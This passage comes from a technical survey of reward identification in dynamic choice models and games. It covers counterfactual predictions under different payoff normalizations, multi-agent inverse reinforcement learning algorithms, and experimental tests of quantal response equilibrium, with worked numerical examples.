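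Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a condition for predicting behaviour that covers almost any change to a single-agent problem. For a new transition law, the condition is that every shaping term under the old law is also a shaping term under the new one. Behaviour can still be predicted after an action is removed if the agent's other actions lead to the same next states as before. After an action is added, behaviour can be predicted only in special cases, because the observer has to know what the new action is worth relative to the existing ones.

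Only three kinds of change to the reward have predictable effects whatever the transition law: adding known amounts, multiplying every reward by the same number, and adding the same number to every reward. A percentage subsidy for entry is not one of them, because its size depends on the entry cost, which the observer may have wrong.

For example, suppose a single firm pays 12 to enter a market, receives 10 when it leaves, and earns 1 per period while active, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. When out of the market, it enters 24% of the time. As in the two-firm market, an observer who sets the exit value to zero infers an entry cost of 2, and one who sets the entry cost to zero infers an exit value of −2. The table shows how often the firm would enter under each set of payoffs if a government subsidised entry.

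| Subsidy | True payoffs | Exit value set to zero | Entry cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat payment of 1.2 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 10% of the entry cost | 39% | 26% | 24% |

The two subsidies are the same amount of money, but the observer must know the true entry cost to predict the effect of the second.

Such errors can also reverse the direction of a prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined a model of how US farmers choose between crops and other uses of land. The model assumed that some of the costs of switching were zero, an assumption they tested against land resale prices and rejected. The original model and their corrected version predicted the same long-run response of land use to higher crop returns. But they predicted opposite changes in the amount of land under crops if replanting crops became more expensive, as it might under a fertiliser tax.

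The observer can still predict behaviour correctly after some changes in the transition law if they can restrict the potential h. Suppose that entry costs, exit values and fixed costs don't vary with demand, and that demand affects only a part of profit that the data identify. The unknown potential then depends only on whether the firm was active last period. If demand becomes more volatile but the firm still controls its own status in the same way, the error above is zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions about changes in market conditions rely on assumptions of this kind, so those predictions are identified if the assumptions are correct.

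### When the other agents adjust

In a game, a payment to one agent can change what the others do, and that brings the hidden dependence into play. Suppose that an observer's normalization gets agent i's reward wrong by d_i(s,a,b), but that the errors cancel under the others' observed policy:

Σ_b π_-i(b|s) d_i(s,a,b) = 0 for every s and a.

The wrong reward fits agent i's behaviour perfectly. It also correctly predicts how agent i would respond to a payment if the others did not react. If their policy changes to π̃_-i, the error in the averaged reward becomes

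Σ_b [π̃_-i(b|s) − π_-i(b|s)] d_i(s,a,b),

which is usually not zero. Agent i's predicted response is then wrong, which makes the predicted responses of the others wrong too.

Two identical party guests show the effect. Each gains g from going if the other goes and k if the other stays home, with λ = 1. Each goes half the time, so the observer learns only that g + k = 0. The host then pays each guest 1 for coming. In the new equilibrium, each guest goes with probability p, where

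log(p/(1 − p)) = 1 + (g − k)(p − 0.5).

| Gain if the other goes, g | Gain if the other stays home, k | Before the payment | After it, if the other still goes half the time | After it, in the new equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 50% | 73% | 84% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| −1 | 1 | 50% | 73% | 66% |

All three pairs of guests behave alike before the payment and would respond alike if only one guest were paid and the other did not react. When both respond, each guest's attendance makes the other more likely to come if they like company and less likely if they avoid it. Each game has only one equilibrium before the payment and one after it, so the different predictions do not come from choosing different equilibria.

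*On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2017) shows the same problem in a market with two firms. In the true model, entry costs 0.2, leaving pays 0.1, and an active firm earns 1.2 if alone and loses 1.2 if its rival is active too. In an alternative model, a firm's payoff is zero unless both firms are active, in which case it depends on which firms were active last period. The payoff shocks are normal rather than Gumbel. Both models produce the same equilibrium play. Kalouptsidi and colleagues then raised the entry cost by 0.25 in both models.

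| Firm last period | Rival last period | Chance firm is active, before | After, rival's policy fixed (both models) | New equilibrium, true model | New equilibrium, alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Out | 57.6% | 52.7% | 63.4% | 51.6% |
| Out | In | 30.5% | 25.7% | 20.7% | 24.3% |
| In | Out | 84.2% | 87.5% | 98.3% | 83.6% |
| In | In | 59.5% | 64.3% | 69.2% | 61.2% |

If the rival's policy stays fixed, the two models' predictions match to three decimal places. In equilibrium, they differ on whether the higher cost makes firms more or less likely to enter an empty market. In the true model, the higher cost protects a lone incumbent from competition, which makes being that incumbent more attractive. The alternative model lacks this incentive because a lone firm earns nothing.

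Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that when a rival changes its behaviour, each firm faces a new transition law, and that predictions usually fail under new transition laws. They therefore conjecture that practically relevant counterfactuals in dynamic games are not identified. But shaping that depends on the joint action cancels out under every opponent policy, so two models that differ only by such shaping have the same equilibria after any known payment. One equilibrium leaves 12 numbers free for each firm in a market like this. Four of them are shaping, so the disagreement must come from the other eight, which describe how payoffs depend on the rival's current action.

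The conjecture is therefore too pessimistic for an observer who has other information about these eight numbers. In the true model, a firm's payoff doesn't depend on its rival's past activity, given what the rival does now. An observer who assumed this, and also set the exit value to zero, would infer an entry cost of 0.1 instead of 0.2. The inferred payoffs would differ from the true ones only by shaping, so this observer would still predict the new equilibrium correctly.

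### One agent's response and the new equilibrium

These examples involve two kinds of prediction. To predict how one agent will respond to a stated opponent policy, the observer needs that agent's reward up to shaping, but not the other agents' rewards. Knowing the agent's reward up to a constant is enough even if the transition law also changes, as Liu and Lin note. This kind of prediction is enough when the opponents will follow a fixed script, or when a firm wants to know how a rival would respond to a plan the firm has committed to.

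To predict the new equilibrium, the observer needs this information about every agent whose behaviour may change. Rich data on American's payoffs, for example, would show how it would respond if Southwest left half its routes, but not whether a new airport fee would make Southwest leave them.

Even an observer who knows the rewards completely may not be able to make a unique prediction, because the changed game can have several equilibria, as the matching game does at low temperatures. The observer must then either assume which equilibrium the players will reach or report them all. Kalouptsidi and colleagues always select a symmetric equilibrium to keep this problem separate from the one they study.

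### Why welfare is harder to predict

Even a correct prediction of behaviour may not show whether the agents are better off. For a single agent, a reward with shaping potential h gives a soft value of V(s) + h(s) instead of V(s), so the observer can't determine the agent's level of welfare. A known payment changes both soft values by the same amount, so the observer can still predict the gain.

This is not true of every change with a predictable effect on behaviour. If all rewards double, the shaping term also doubles and still doesn't affect choices. But the new soft value contains 2h(s) where the old one contained h(s), so the predicted gain is wrong by h(s). Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that predicting the change in welfare requires an additional condition, which holds, for example, when the change to the game doesn't affect the reward and transitions of one action.

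Games add the effects that agents have on each other. In the one-shot giving game, the effect x of a gift on the receiver has no influence on how often players give. If a government pays 1 for each gift, which covers the giver's cost, both players give half the time, again whatever x is. The effect on welfare depends on x:

| Effect of a gift on the receiver, x | Chance of giving, before and after | Change in each player's welfare, minus the cost of the payments |
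|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27%, 50% | +0.57 |
| 1 | 27%, 50% | +0.11 |
| −1 | 27%, 50% | −0.35 |

These figures include the entropy bonus. The observer can predict behaviour exactly but can't tell whether the policy helps or harms the players.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

When a counterfactual is not identified, the observer can still report the range of predictions that fit the data. If the two party guests are identical and the observer knows that every gain from going is between −1 and 1, each guest will go between 66% and 84% of the time after the payment. The observer can be certain that attendance will rise, but not by how much.

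In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) develop this approach for single agents. They keep every reward that fits the observed choices and satisfies a few mild assumptions, then search for the highest and lowest values of the outcome of interest. They prove that if the outcome is a single number, such as average welfare, and varies continuously with the reward and behaviour, its possible values form an interval, so these two searches are enough. In a game, the observer would have to solve for the new equilibria under each candidate set of rewards, and the bounds would have to cover the outcomes of all those equilibria.

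Their method lets the observer predict behaviour without first recovering the reward. The range of predicted behaviour tends to have far fewer dimensions than the set of possible rewards. If a policy changes only L of the agent's rewards and leaves the rewards for one action unchanged, the predicted choice probabilities can vary in at most L independent directions.

They first tested the method on a simulated firm that can enter or leave a market with high or low demand. A subsidy covers 20% of the entry cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues add assumptions in three stages:

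1. Staying out pays zero, variable profits are known, and fixed and entry costs are not negative.
2. Profits rise with demand, and entering costs at least one period's profit but no more than the expected profit from staying forever.
3. The exit value does not depend on demand.

| Effect of the subsidy | True value | Stage 1 | Stages 1 and 2 | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the market, percentage points | −6.4 | −12.4 to 0 | −12.4 to −3.4 | −12.4 to −4.2 |
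| Average value of the firm | 0.95 | 0 to 1.82 | 0.45 to 1.82 | 0.64 to 1.82 |

The subsidy reduces the time that the firm spends in the market because cheaper re-entry also makes it more willing to leave. Under the assumptions of the first two stages, the observer can be sure of this reduction without knowing the entry cost or the exit value. These assumptions also rule out the usual normalization, an exit value of zero, because no payoffs with that exit value fit the firm's behaviour.

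Kalouptsidi and colleagues then returned to a 2007 study of export subsidies in Colombia by Das, Roberts and Tybout, who set the value of leaving the export market to zero and assumed that entry and fixed costs did not vary with market conditions. They found that subsidising export revenue produced the most exports per peso, followed by subsidising fixed costs and then entry costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used the same records of 64 knitted-fabric producers from 1981 to 1991, but replaced the earlier assumptions with the three stages above. The table shows the estimated gain in export revenue per peso of subsidy.

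| Subsidy | Stage 1 | Stages 1 and 2 | All stages | 90% confidence interval, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 13.5 to 18.0 |
| 28% of fixed costs | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 | 11.0 to 13.7 |
| 25% of entry costs | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 | 5.0 to 13.6 |

The revenue subsidy has a single estimate at every stage because the observer can calculate its amount from recorded revenue. The other two subsidies depend on costs that the data don't determine. The first two stages are enough to rank the revenue subsidy highest, but the order of the other two depends on the assumption that exit values don't vary with market conditions. If they do vary, firms with low export revenue might gain most from leaving. An entry subsidy would then encourage these firms to enter and leave repeatedly while more productive exporters stayed,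 which would make the subsidy more effective.

These ranges show the uncertainty that would remain even if the estimated choice probabilities were exact. The confidence intervals also allow for sampling error, and with only 64 firms, they are much wider. The interval for the entry subsidy contains almost the whole interval for the fixed-cost subsidy, so even under all three stages of assumptions, the data provide only weak evidence about which subsidy works better.

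## Algorithms that learn rewards from recorded play

Methods that produce bounds keep every reward that fits the recorded play, but most learning algorithms return one reward per agent. The data alone don't determine which one, so the result also depends on other factors, such as a penalty on large rewards, a limit on what the reward can depend on, or the point where the search starts.

Researchers usually test these algorithms in simulated games, where they know the true rewards. Many tests nevertheless compare only behaviour, so any rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true ones will pass.

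### Responding to what the others actually do

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method that later work most often uses as a baseline. It assumes a different equilibrium from logit QRE, which they call the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In each state, the agents take turns revising their actions. Agent i sees the others' current joint action b and draws its own action with probability

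P_i(a|s,b) = exp(Q_i(s,a,b)/λ) / Σ_a' exp(Q_i(s,a',b)/λ).

After many revisions, the joint actions settle into stable frequencies, which form the joint policy.

A player in the new equilibrium responds to what the others are actually doing, whereas a logit QRE player averages over what they might do. Suppose two party guests each gain 2 from going if the other goes and nothing if the other stays home, with λ = 1. In the new equilibrium, both go 71% of the time. Each guest goes 88% of the time when the other does and 50% of the time when the other doesn't. The log-odds of going are therefore 2 and 0, which equal the gains because λ = 1, so an observer can work out both gains from the record of who went.

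More generally, if the recorded frequencies of agent i's actions, given b, match its response formula, then

r_i(s,a,b) = λ log π_i(a|s,b) + V_i(s,b) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b) Σ_b' π_-i(b'|s') V_i(s',b').

Only the MB values V_i(s,b) are free. M of them are shaping numbers, and the other M(B − 1) are for rewards that depend only on the state and the others' actions. With three agents, ten states and five actions per agent, 250 of an agent's 1,250 rewards stay free, compared with 1,210 under logit QRE.

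The frequencies match the formula when the agents share a reward, but may not when their interests conflict. Suppose player 1 wins 1 for matching, player 2 wins 1 for mismatching, and player 2 always revises last. At λ = 1, the recorded actions mismatch 73% of the time, so an observer using the formula would wrongly infer that both players want to mismatch. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the responses may not fit any single joint distribution, but their proof that the estimator finds the right rewards assumes that they do.

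The extra information also disappears if the recorded agents act independently given the state, as in a logit QRE. Agent i's action frequencies are then the same for every b, and the formula implies that its preferences between actions, measured by Q_i, don't depend on b either. All four party guests with the same weekly record would appear indifferent to company. Indifference fits their behaviour, but the method infers it only because of the equilibrium assumption. If both guests stay home when it rains and the observer hasn't recorded the weather, their actions will be correlated and the method will instead infer a taste for company.

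### Telling recorded play from generated play

The joint frequencies have no simple formula, so Yu and colleagues replace their likelihood with a pseudo-likelihood, the product of each agent's probability of its own action given the others' actions. They approximate this objective by training two neural networks for each agent. One generates actions with probability q(a|s). The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an action came from the record as

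D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q(a|s)).

The discriminator learns f by trying to separate recorded from generated play, and the generator learns to maximise f − log q, which is a reward of f plus an entropy bonus. If training succeeds, the generator copies the recorded policy and f approaches the log-probability of the recorded action. As a reward, this f describes an agent with no reason to look ahead, so Yu and colleagues split it into a reward g and a shaping term:

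f = g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s).

This form comes from a single-agent method. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that the method recovers the reward up to a constant if the true reward and g depend only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the transition law meets a further condition. For the driver who chooses North 75% of the time, a g that depends only on the current district must equal reward B, the payment for being in North, plus a constant. If g can also depend on the action, reward A, the payment for choosing North, fits equally well with a different h. Yu and colleagues let g depend on the action, so their shaping term does not determine which reward is right.

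In the implemented algorithm, g depends on the agent's own action but not the others', and the generators act independently. The learned g therefore can't show how an agent's reward depends on the others' current actions, even if the agents' recorded actions are correlated.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, using 200 episodes of 50 steps from agents trained on the true rewards. In a task where three agents try to reach three landmarks, the learned policies scored −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the recorded agents and −52.8 for MA-GAIL, a method designed only to imitate. They also measured the correlation between true and learned total rewards across trajectories. In a competitive task where one agent tries to keep another from a target, the average correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL.

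Such correlations can miss shaping, because shaping terms cancel along a trajectory. If the driver's true reward is B and the observer infers A, the discounted totals of the two rewards over 50-step trips from the same district have a correlation of almost exactly 1. Correlation is better at detecting a reward's hidden dependence on other agents' actions. If a party guest enjoys the party only in company and the observer infers indifference, the correlation between true and inferred totals is about 0.46 when the other guest goes half the time.

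*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020), which models players with limited foresight about each other, also measured the correlation between learned and true rewards, and found a closer match than inferring each agent's reward separately gave. The 2019 method needed many samples and had been tested only with a few agents. Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) addressed these limitations in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*.

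### Fitting the soft-Bellman equilibrium

Chen and colleagues search for rewards whose equilibrium reproduces the recorded frequencies. The rewards in their affine Markov games are b + Cy, where b is constant and y lists how often each player takes each action in each of its states, with later dates discounted. At temperature one, the equilibrium conditions are

log y = log(Ky) + b + Cy − Hᵀv,

Hy = q.

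Ky is the total frequency of each state, so log y − log(Ky) is the log-policy. Hᵀv is the soft value of the current state minus the discounted expected soft value of the next. The first line is therefore the logit rule. The second line makes the frequencies consistent with the transition laws and the starting distribution q.

The algorithm starts with random b and C and repeats four steps:

1. It solves the equilibrium conditions for y by nonlinear least squares.
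2. It measures the squared distance between y and the recorded frequencies.
3. It differentiates the equilibrium conditions to find how small changes in b and C would change this distance.
4. It moves b and C in the direction that reduces the distance, then replaces them with the nearest values that satisfy any constraints.

The search stops when the distance hardly changes. Its result depends on the starting point because many values of b and C give the same equilibrium. For example, replacing b with b + Cy and C with zero in any solution leaves every reward at that equilibrium, and therefore the behaviour, unchanged.

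Chen and colleagues tested the method on two predators and one prey in a five-by-five grid. They used 100 recorded trajectories of six steps and ran the search from ten random starts. The final squared distance was below 1, versus more than 590 for a baseline that set the coupling between players to zero. They conclude that accounting for the coupling is important, but a model without coupling can fit any single equilibrium equally well if b is unrestricted, so the gap must come from the search or from limits on b.

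The comparison covered frequencies and policies but not rewards, although the simulator's reward for catching the prey was available. The method also assigned a reward to the prey, which moved at random within limits, so a good fit does not show that a player had a goal.

### Learning the averaged values first

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) works directly with action values averaged over the other agents' policies. This averaging reduces the game to a single-agent problem, as logit QRE allows. The paper then applies *IQ-Learn* (2021), a single-agent method that learns the action values and calculates the reward from them. On a simulated hopping robot, *IQ-Learn* achieved a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true total rewards per episode, though this measure can miss reward shaping.

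At temperature one, with dates weighted by the discount factor, the objective that Haynam and colleagues minimise simplifies to

−E[log π_i(a|s)] + ¼E[r̄_i(s,a)²],

where the averages are over the recorded play. The first term rewards a good fit to the recorded actions. Shaping doesn't affect it, so the second term, which penalises large averaged rewards, chooses the potential. Among the rewards that fit the driver exactly, the one with the smallest mean square pays 0.88 for choosing North and 0.44 for being there, minus 0.99 at every date. It is a compromise between rewards A and B, and would be wrong if either were true. (The shortest weight vector of Liao and colleagues is a similar choice.)

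A second step looks for rewards r_i(s,a,b) that have the learned averages. Many rewards do, so the algorithm uses another penalty to choose among them. Haynam and colleagues leave the form of this penalty open, but a common choice, the sum of squared rewards, can make an agent's reward seem to depend on other agents' actions when it doesn't. Suppose one party guest gains 1 from going, whether or not a second guest goes, and the second guest goes 80% of the time. The rewards with the right average and the smallest sum of squares are 1.18 for going when the second guest goes and 0.29 for going alone. The first guest seems to prefer company only because the second guest usually went. If the second guest stopped going, these rewards would predict that the first goes 57% of the time, while the true rewards give 73%.

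Haynam and colleagues tested three games. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour and can earn more by standing on purple gems at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare soup together. In the driving game, four cars cross an intersection. The table shows average returns, per agent in Gems and summed over agents in the other two games.

| Policies | Gems | Overcooked | Driving |
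|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded agents | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Haynam and colleagues | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| *IQ-Learn* with all agents' actions as inputs | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Yu and colleagues | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

Haynam and colleagues compute their policies from the averaged action values. The second step then calculates the rewards r_i(s,a,b), which have no effect on these scores, so even a perfect score would not show whether the rewards are correct.

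In a separate comparison of rewards, the reported mean squared error was 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines'. Mean squared error is a stricter test than correlation because it also detects errors in shaping, scale and constants. But most true rewards in Overcooked are zero. The recorded cooks delivered about 1.2 soups per 50-step episode, so they received a reward on only about one step in 40. A method that favours small rewards therefore has an advantage, even if it doesn't learn which events earn a reward. A test with new partners or a new transition law would show whether the learned rewards predict behaviour outside the recorded game.

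### Two approaches from 2026

*MA-UITD* (2026) learns from a fixed record and assumes that each agent's reward depends only on the state it reaches. The driver can therefore prefer arriving in North, but not the act of choosing it. The paper seeks a representative reward rather than the unique true one, and tests whether that reward makes the recorded actions more likely than alternatives. This test suits the paper's aim but evaluates only behaviour.

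Bergerault and colleagues instead let the observer take part in the game. In each round of a repeated one-shot game, the observer commits to a policy and sees how a logit player responds. They judge an inferred reward by how much worse the observer does when it chooses its policy using that reward rather than the true one, so errors that don't affect the choice aren't counted.

Suppose two guests, A and B, are invited to a recurring party. A wants B to come, and has so far gone half the time. If A always went, B's attendance would rise from 73% to 88% if B enjoys the party only in company, but fall to 50% if B enjoys it only alone.

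Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no single observed policy is enough to make the observer's loss arbitrarily small, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm chooses policies that are informative about the other player's reward, which they assume is linear in d known features. After K rounds, its loss is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithms, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√K rate in every game. They report that choosing policies this way improved both the recovered rewards and the observer's results in simulations that included rangers learning what poachers want.

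## When the agents are not in the assumed equilibrium

All of these algorithms assume that the recorded agents follow a particular model of play. Logit QRE assumes that each agent's noise has the logit form, that the data come from one equilibrium, that each agent knows how the others play, and that the agents choose independently given the state. Some reward will fit a single record of play even if these assumptions are false, so a false assumption usually leads to a wrong reward rather than a poor fit.

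### How much depends on the logit form

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, if the observer is free to choose the distribution of the payoff shocks, QRE can fit any behaviour that gives every action positive probability in any one-shot game. The shocks can be independent with mean zero, as long as their distribution can differ between actions.

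For example, suppose that an agent's second action is worth 1 more than its first. The first action's shock is 1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero, and the second action's shock is always zero. The agent then takes the first action 90% of the time, because a shock of 1.5 outweighs the difference in value. An observer who assumed logit noise with λ = 1 would infer that the first action is worth 2.2 more than the second, when it is actually worth 1 less.

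Haile and colleagues conclude that if payoffs are unknown and the shocks are this loosely restricted, play in a single game may reveal nothing about the payoffs. The inversion recovers rewards from choice frequencies only because the observer fixes the noise distribution in advance.

Goeree and colleagues proposed regular QRE in response to an early draft of this result. They place four conditions directly on choice probabilities: every action has positive probability, the probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs, raising one action's expected payoff makes that action more likely, and actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones. The last condition rules out the example above. In a one-shot game, an observer who assumes only regular QRE can rank an agent's actions by averaged reward, but can't tell how much those rewards differ.

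Even the inferred ranking of actions can be wrong if some actions share a shock. Suppose a commuter values a car and two identical buses equally, and the same shock affects both buses. The commuter takes the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. The logit formula implies that the car is worth 0.69λ more than either bus.

### Testing quantal response across games

One can test QRE without assuming logit noise by comparing play across games with different payoffs, provided the shocks have the same distribution in every game. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016) developed such a test for experiments with known payoffs.

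Let u_j be the expected payoff of action j, given how the others play, and let φ(u) be the expected value of the best action once the agent has seen its shocks. For logit noise, φ is the soft value. Whatever the shock distribution, φ is convex, and its slope with respect to u_j is the probability of choosing action j. If u and π describe one game and u' and π' another, convexity requires

Σ_j (u'_j − u_j)(π'_j − π_j) ≥ 0.

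So, on balance, choices must move towards the actions whose expected payoffs rose most. With more than two games and more than two actions, longer cycles of games add further inequalities.

Melo and colleagues had 96 students play a set of four card games. Two players each chose one of three cards, and only the row player's payoffs differed between games. The pooled data rejected QRE, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0, and all the violations came from the row role. Their reported choice frequencies show what went wrong. Game 4 paid the row player 20 instead of 10 when both players chose the first card:

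| Row player's card | Expected payoff, game 1 | Expected payoff, game 4 | Chosen, game 1 | Chosen, game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.2 | 17.8 | 27% | 47% |
| Second | 16.5 | 19.7 | 35% | 22% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 17.3 | 38% | 31% |

The second card's expected payoff rose most, because column players chose the first card more often and the second card pays the row player 30 against it. But row players chose the second card less often. The second card was the best of the three, but an observer who used the logit formula to infer payoffs from game 4 would conclude that it was the worst.

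Testing each student separately gave fewer rejections. The test rejected quantal response for 29 of the 96 students at the 5% level, when it used each student's own play in the other role as a proxy for the opponents' behaviour. The lack of rejection for the other 67 is weak evidence that they were quantal responders, because each student played a game only 10 or 20 times, whereas the simulations that showed the test to be powerful used at least 1,000 plays.

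Both the test and the inversion can also fail because agents differ. Suppose that half of a population has λ = 0.5 and half has λ = 2. The population's log-odds of choosing one action over another are 1.11 if that action is worth 1 more, and 2.76 if it is worth 4 more. An observer who treated the population as one logit agent would conclude that the second difference in value was 2.5 times the first, instead of four times. Inverting each agent's play separately avoids this error, if there is enough data on each agent.

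In *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) estimate both the shock distribution and the value players place on money from how choices vary across games, instead of assuming them. In their experiment, 100 participants in Vienna each played 200 rounds of a matching game in which one player gains from a match and the other from a mismatch, and the payoffs changed between rounds.

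| Assumptions about each participant | Share for whom the test rejects quantal response |
|---|---|
| Logit noise, and value proportional to money | 70% |
| Only one of these | About 50% |
| Neither | 30% |

When Hoelzemann and colleagues treated all participants in a role as one player, the test rejected QRE under every specification. With flexible noise, QRE still achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random guessing. The estimated noise had more small errors and more very large ones than the logistic distribution. Participants also overvalued whichever action was at the top of the screen by about €3, or 6% of the maximum reward. An observer who assumed logit noise would mistake this bias for part of the reward.

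Their simulations suggest caution in interpreting rejections of logit QRE. When players were in a QRE with asymmetric noise, a test that assumed logit noise rejected QRE in every simulated sample of 2,000 rounds. The flexible test rejected it in about 8% of samples, close to the intended 5%.

An observer who can run experiments could therefore estimate each agent's noise in games with known payoffs, then use that estimate in place of the logit formula when the payoffs are unknown. This works only if the noise stays the same, and Haile and colleagues cite evidence that it often doesn't. The best-fitting noise varied with payoff size in some experiments and changed as players gained experience in others. If an agent's temperature doubles when its rewards double, its behaviour stays the same, and an observer who assumes a fixed temperature will infer that the rewards never changed. The methods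 that combine several environments have the same weakness.

### Records that mix several equilibria

At λ = 0.25, the matching game has two lopsided equilibria, in which each player chooses the first action about 98% or 2% of the time. Let u be a player's gain from choosing the first action when the other player does, and v the gain when the other chooses the second. The true values are 1 and −1. If an observer sees the two equilibria separately, the inversion gives

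0.979u + 0.021v = 0.957,

0.021u + 0.979v = −0.957,

and the solution is u = 1 and v = −1, up to rounding. The two equilibria serve as two opponent policies.

Now suppose that 70% of the records come from the first equilibrium and 30% from the second, and the observer pools them. Each player appears to choose the first action 69% of the time, so the inversion gives

0.69u + 0.31v = 0.20.

The true values make the left side 0.38, so the pooled data rule out the true reward. If the observer also assumes that the two actions are interchangeable, so that v = −u, the inferred prize for matching is 0.53, about half its true size. An observer who instead knew the prize and estimated the temperature would get 0.47, when the true value is 0.25. In both cases the inferred game has a logit QRE in which each player chooses the first action 69% of the time, so the observer cannot detect the error from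 the individual frequencies.

The joint frequencies show that the players' actions are correlated. If each player independently chose the first action 69% of the time, they would match in 57% of rounds, but they match in 96%. Haile and colleagues note that an observer can test whether actions are independent. Correlation within a state does not by itself show that the record mixes equilibria, since an unrecorded signal, such as a traffic light, could also cause it. But if the correlation arises because different markets are in different equilibria, it will disappear when the observer looks at one market at a time.

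Economists often have too few observations of each market to estimate its policies separately. Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016), in *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games*, propose three tests of whether markets are similar enough to combine:

- The first compares choice probabilities and transition laws across markets.
- The second compares the steady-state distribution, which is the share of time that each market spends in each state in the long run.
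- The third compares the distribution of later states among markets that start in the same state.

Markets with the same transition law but different equilibria usually spend different amounts of time in each state. In simulations, Otsu and colleagues found that the steady-state test had high power even with few markets and periods. They also applied the tests to the data used in a 2012 study of the US cement industry.

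If the test rejects, the observer should not pool the markets. Failure to reject supports pooling but does not prove that it is valid. A rejection does not identify the cause, because markets can differ in their payoffs as well as their equilibria. The safest response is to invert each market, or each group of similar markets, separately. Combining the resulting equations, as in the matching game, requires a further reason to believe that payoffs are the same across markets.

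### Mistaken beliefs

The row players in the card experiment may have misjudged their opponents. A row player who expected the column player to choose all three cards equally often would value the cards in game 4 at 20, 16.7 and 16.7, and so favour the first card, as the students did. Differences in noise among the students can't explain this pattern, because if every student chose the better card more often, the group would too.

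When agent i believes that the others follow some policy π̃_-i, the inversion holds with π̃_-i in place of π_-i in both the averaged reward and the averaged transition law. The observer sees what the others do but not what agent i expects them to do, so any difference between the two becomes error in the inferred reward.

An exclusion restriction can help separate beliefs from payoffs. Suppose a firm decides once whether to enter a market, with λ = 1. It earns 2 if alone and loses 1 if its rival enters too, so its log-odds of entering are 2 − 3B, where B is the probability it assigns to its rival entering. The exclusion restriction is that the rival's cost affects the rival's behaviour but not the firm's profit. The last three columns show the firm's log-odds of entering under different beliefs.

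| Rival's cost | Chance that the rival enters | Correct beliefs | Believes 80% at medium cost | Believes 70%, 50% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| High | 10% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

If the firm's beliefs are correct, its log-odds are linear in the rival's true probability of entering, as in the test of an exclusion restriction. The log-odds in the fourth column do not lie on a line. If the observer has reason to think that the firm's beliefs are correct when the rival's cost is low or high, those two points determine both payoffs. The remaining log-odds of −0.4 then imply that the firm believes the rival will enter with probability 80%.

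In the last column, the firm underestimates how much the rival's cost matters. The points lie on a line again, so the test detects no problem. But the slope is half what it should be, so the observer infers that competition costs the firm 1.5 instead of 3.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, developed this approach for dynamic games. They show that an exclusion restriction makes it possible to test whether beliefs are correct, and that knowing a firm's beliefs at two values of the excluded variable is enough to recover its other beliefs and some features of its payoffs. They applied the method to McDonald's and Burger King's decisions about where to open restaurants, assuming that each chain's beliefs were correct near the other's existing restaurants. They found evidence of mistaken beliefs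 elsewhere. Assuming correct beliefs everywhere made competition appear substantially weaker than it was.

The weak point is that the observer must choose where to trust the firm's beliefs, and the data can't confirm that choice. In experiments, the observer can ask players what they expect, but the answers are noisy. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2020) asked subjects for their beliefs about the same game several times without feedback, and most subjects' answers varied. They argue that neither learning nor measurement error explains this variation. They also found systematic violations both of QRE and of a rival model that puts the noise in beliefs instead of actions.

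Tests of QRE can detect some mistaken beliefs without identifying them as the cause. When Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated players who each assume that the opponent reasons one step less than they do, their flexible test rejected QRE in at least 98% of samples of 2,000 rounds. But they note that the test could also reject QRE because players care about each other's payoffs or don't maximise expected utility.

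### Shared signals and communication

If agents can talk, or can see something the observer can't, they can partly predict what the others will do, so the inversion uses the wrong opponent policy.

Suppose the two players in the matching game see a public signal before each round. The signal points to the first action with probability 70% and to the second otherwise, and they play the corresponding lopsided equilibrium. The record looks exactly like the pooled record above, so the inversion again rules out the true reward. Analyzing each market separately no longer helps, because the signal changes from round to round.

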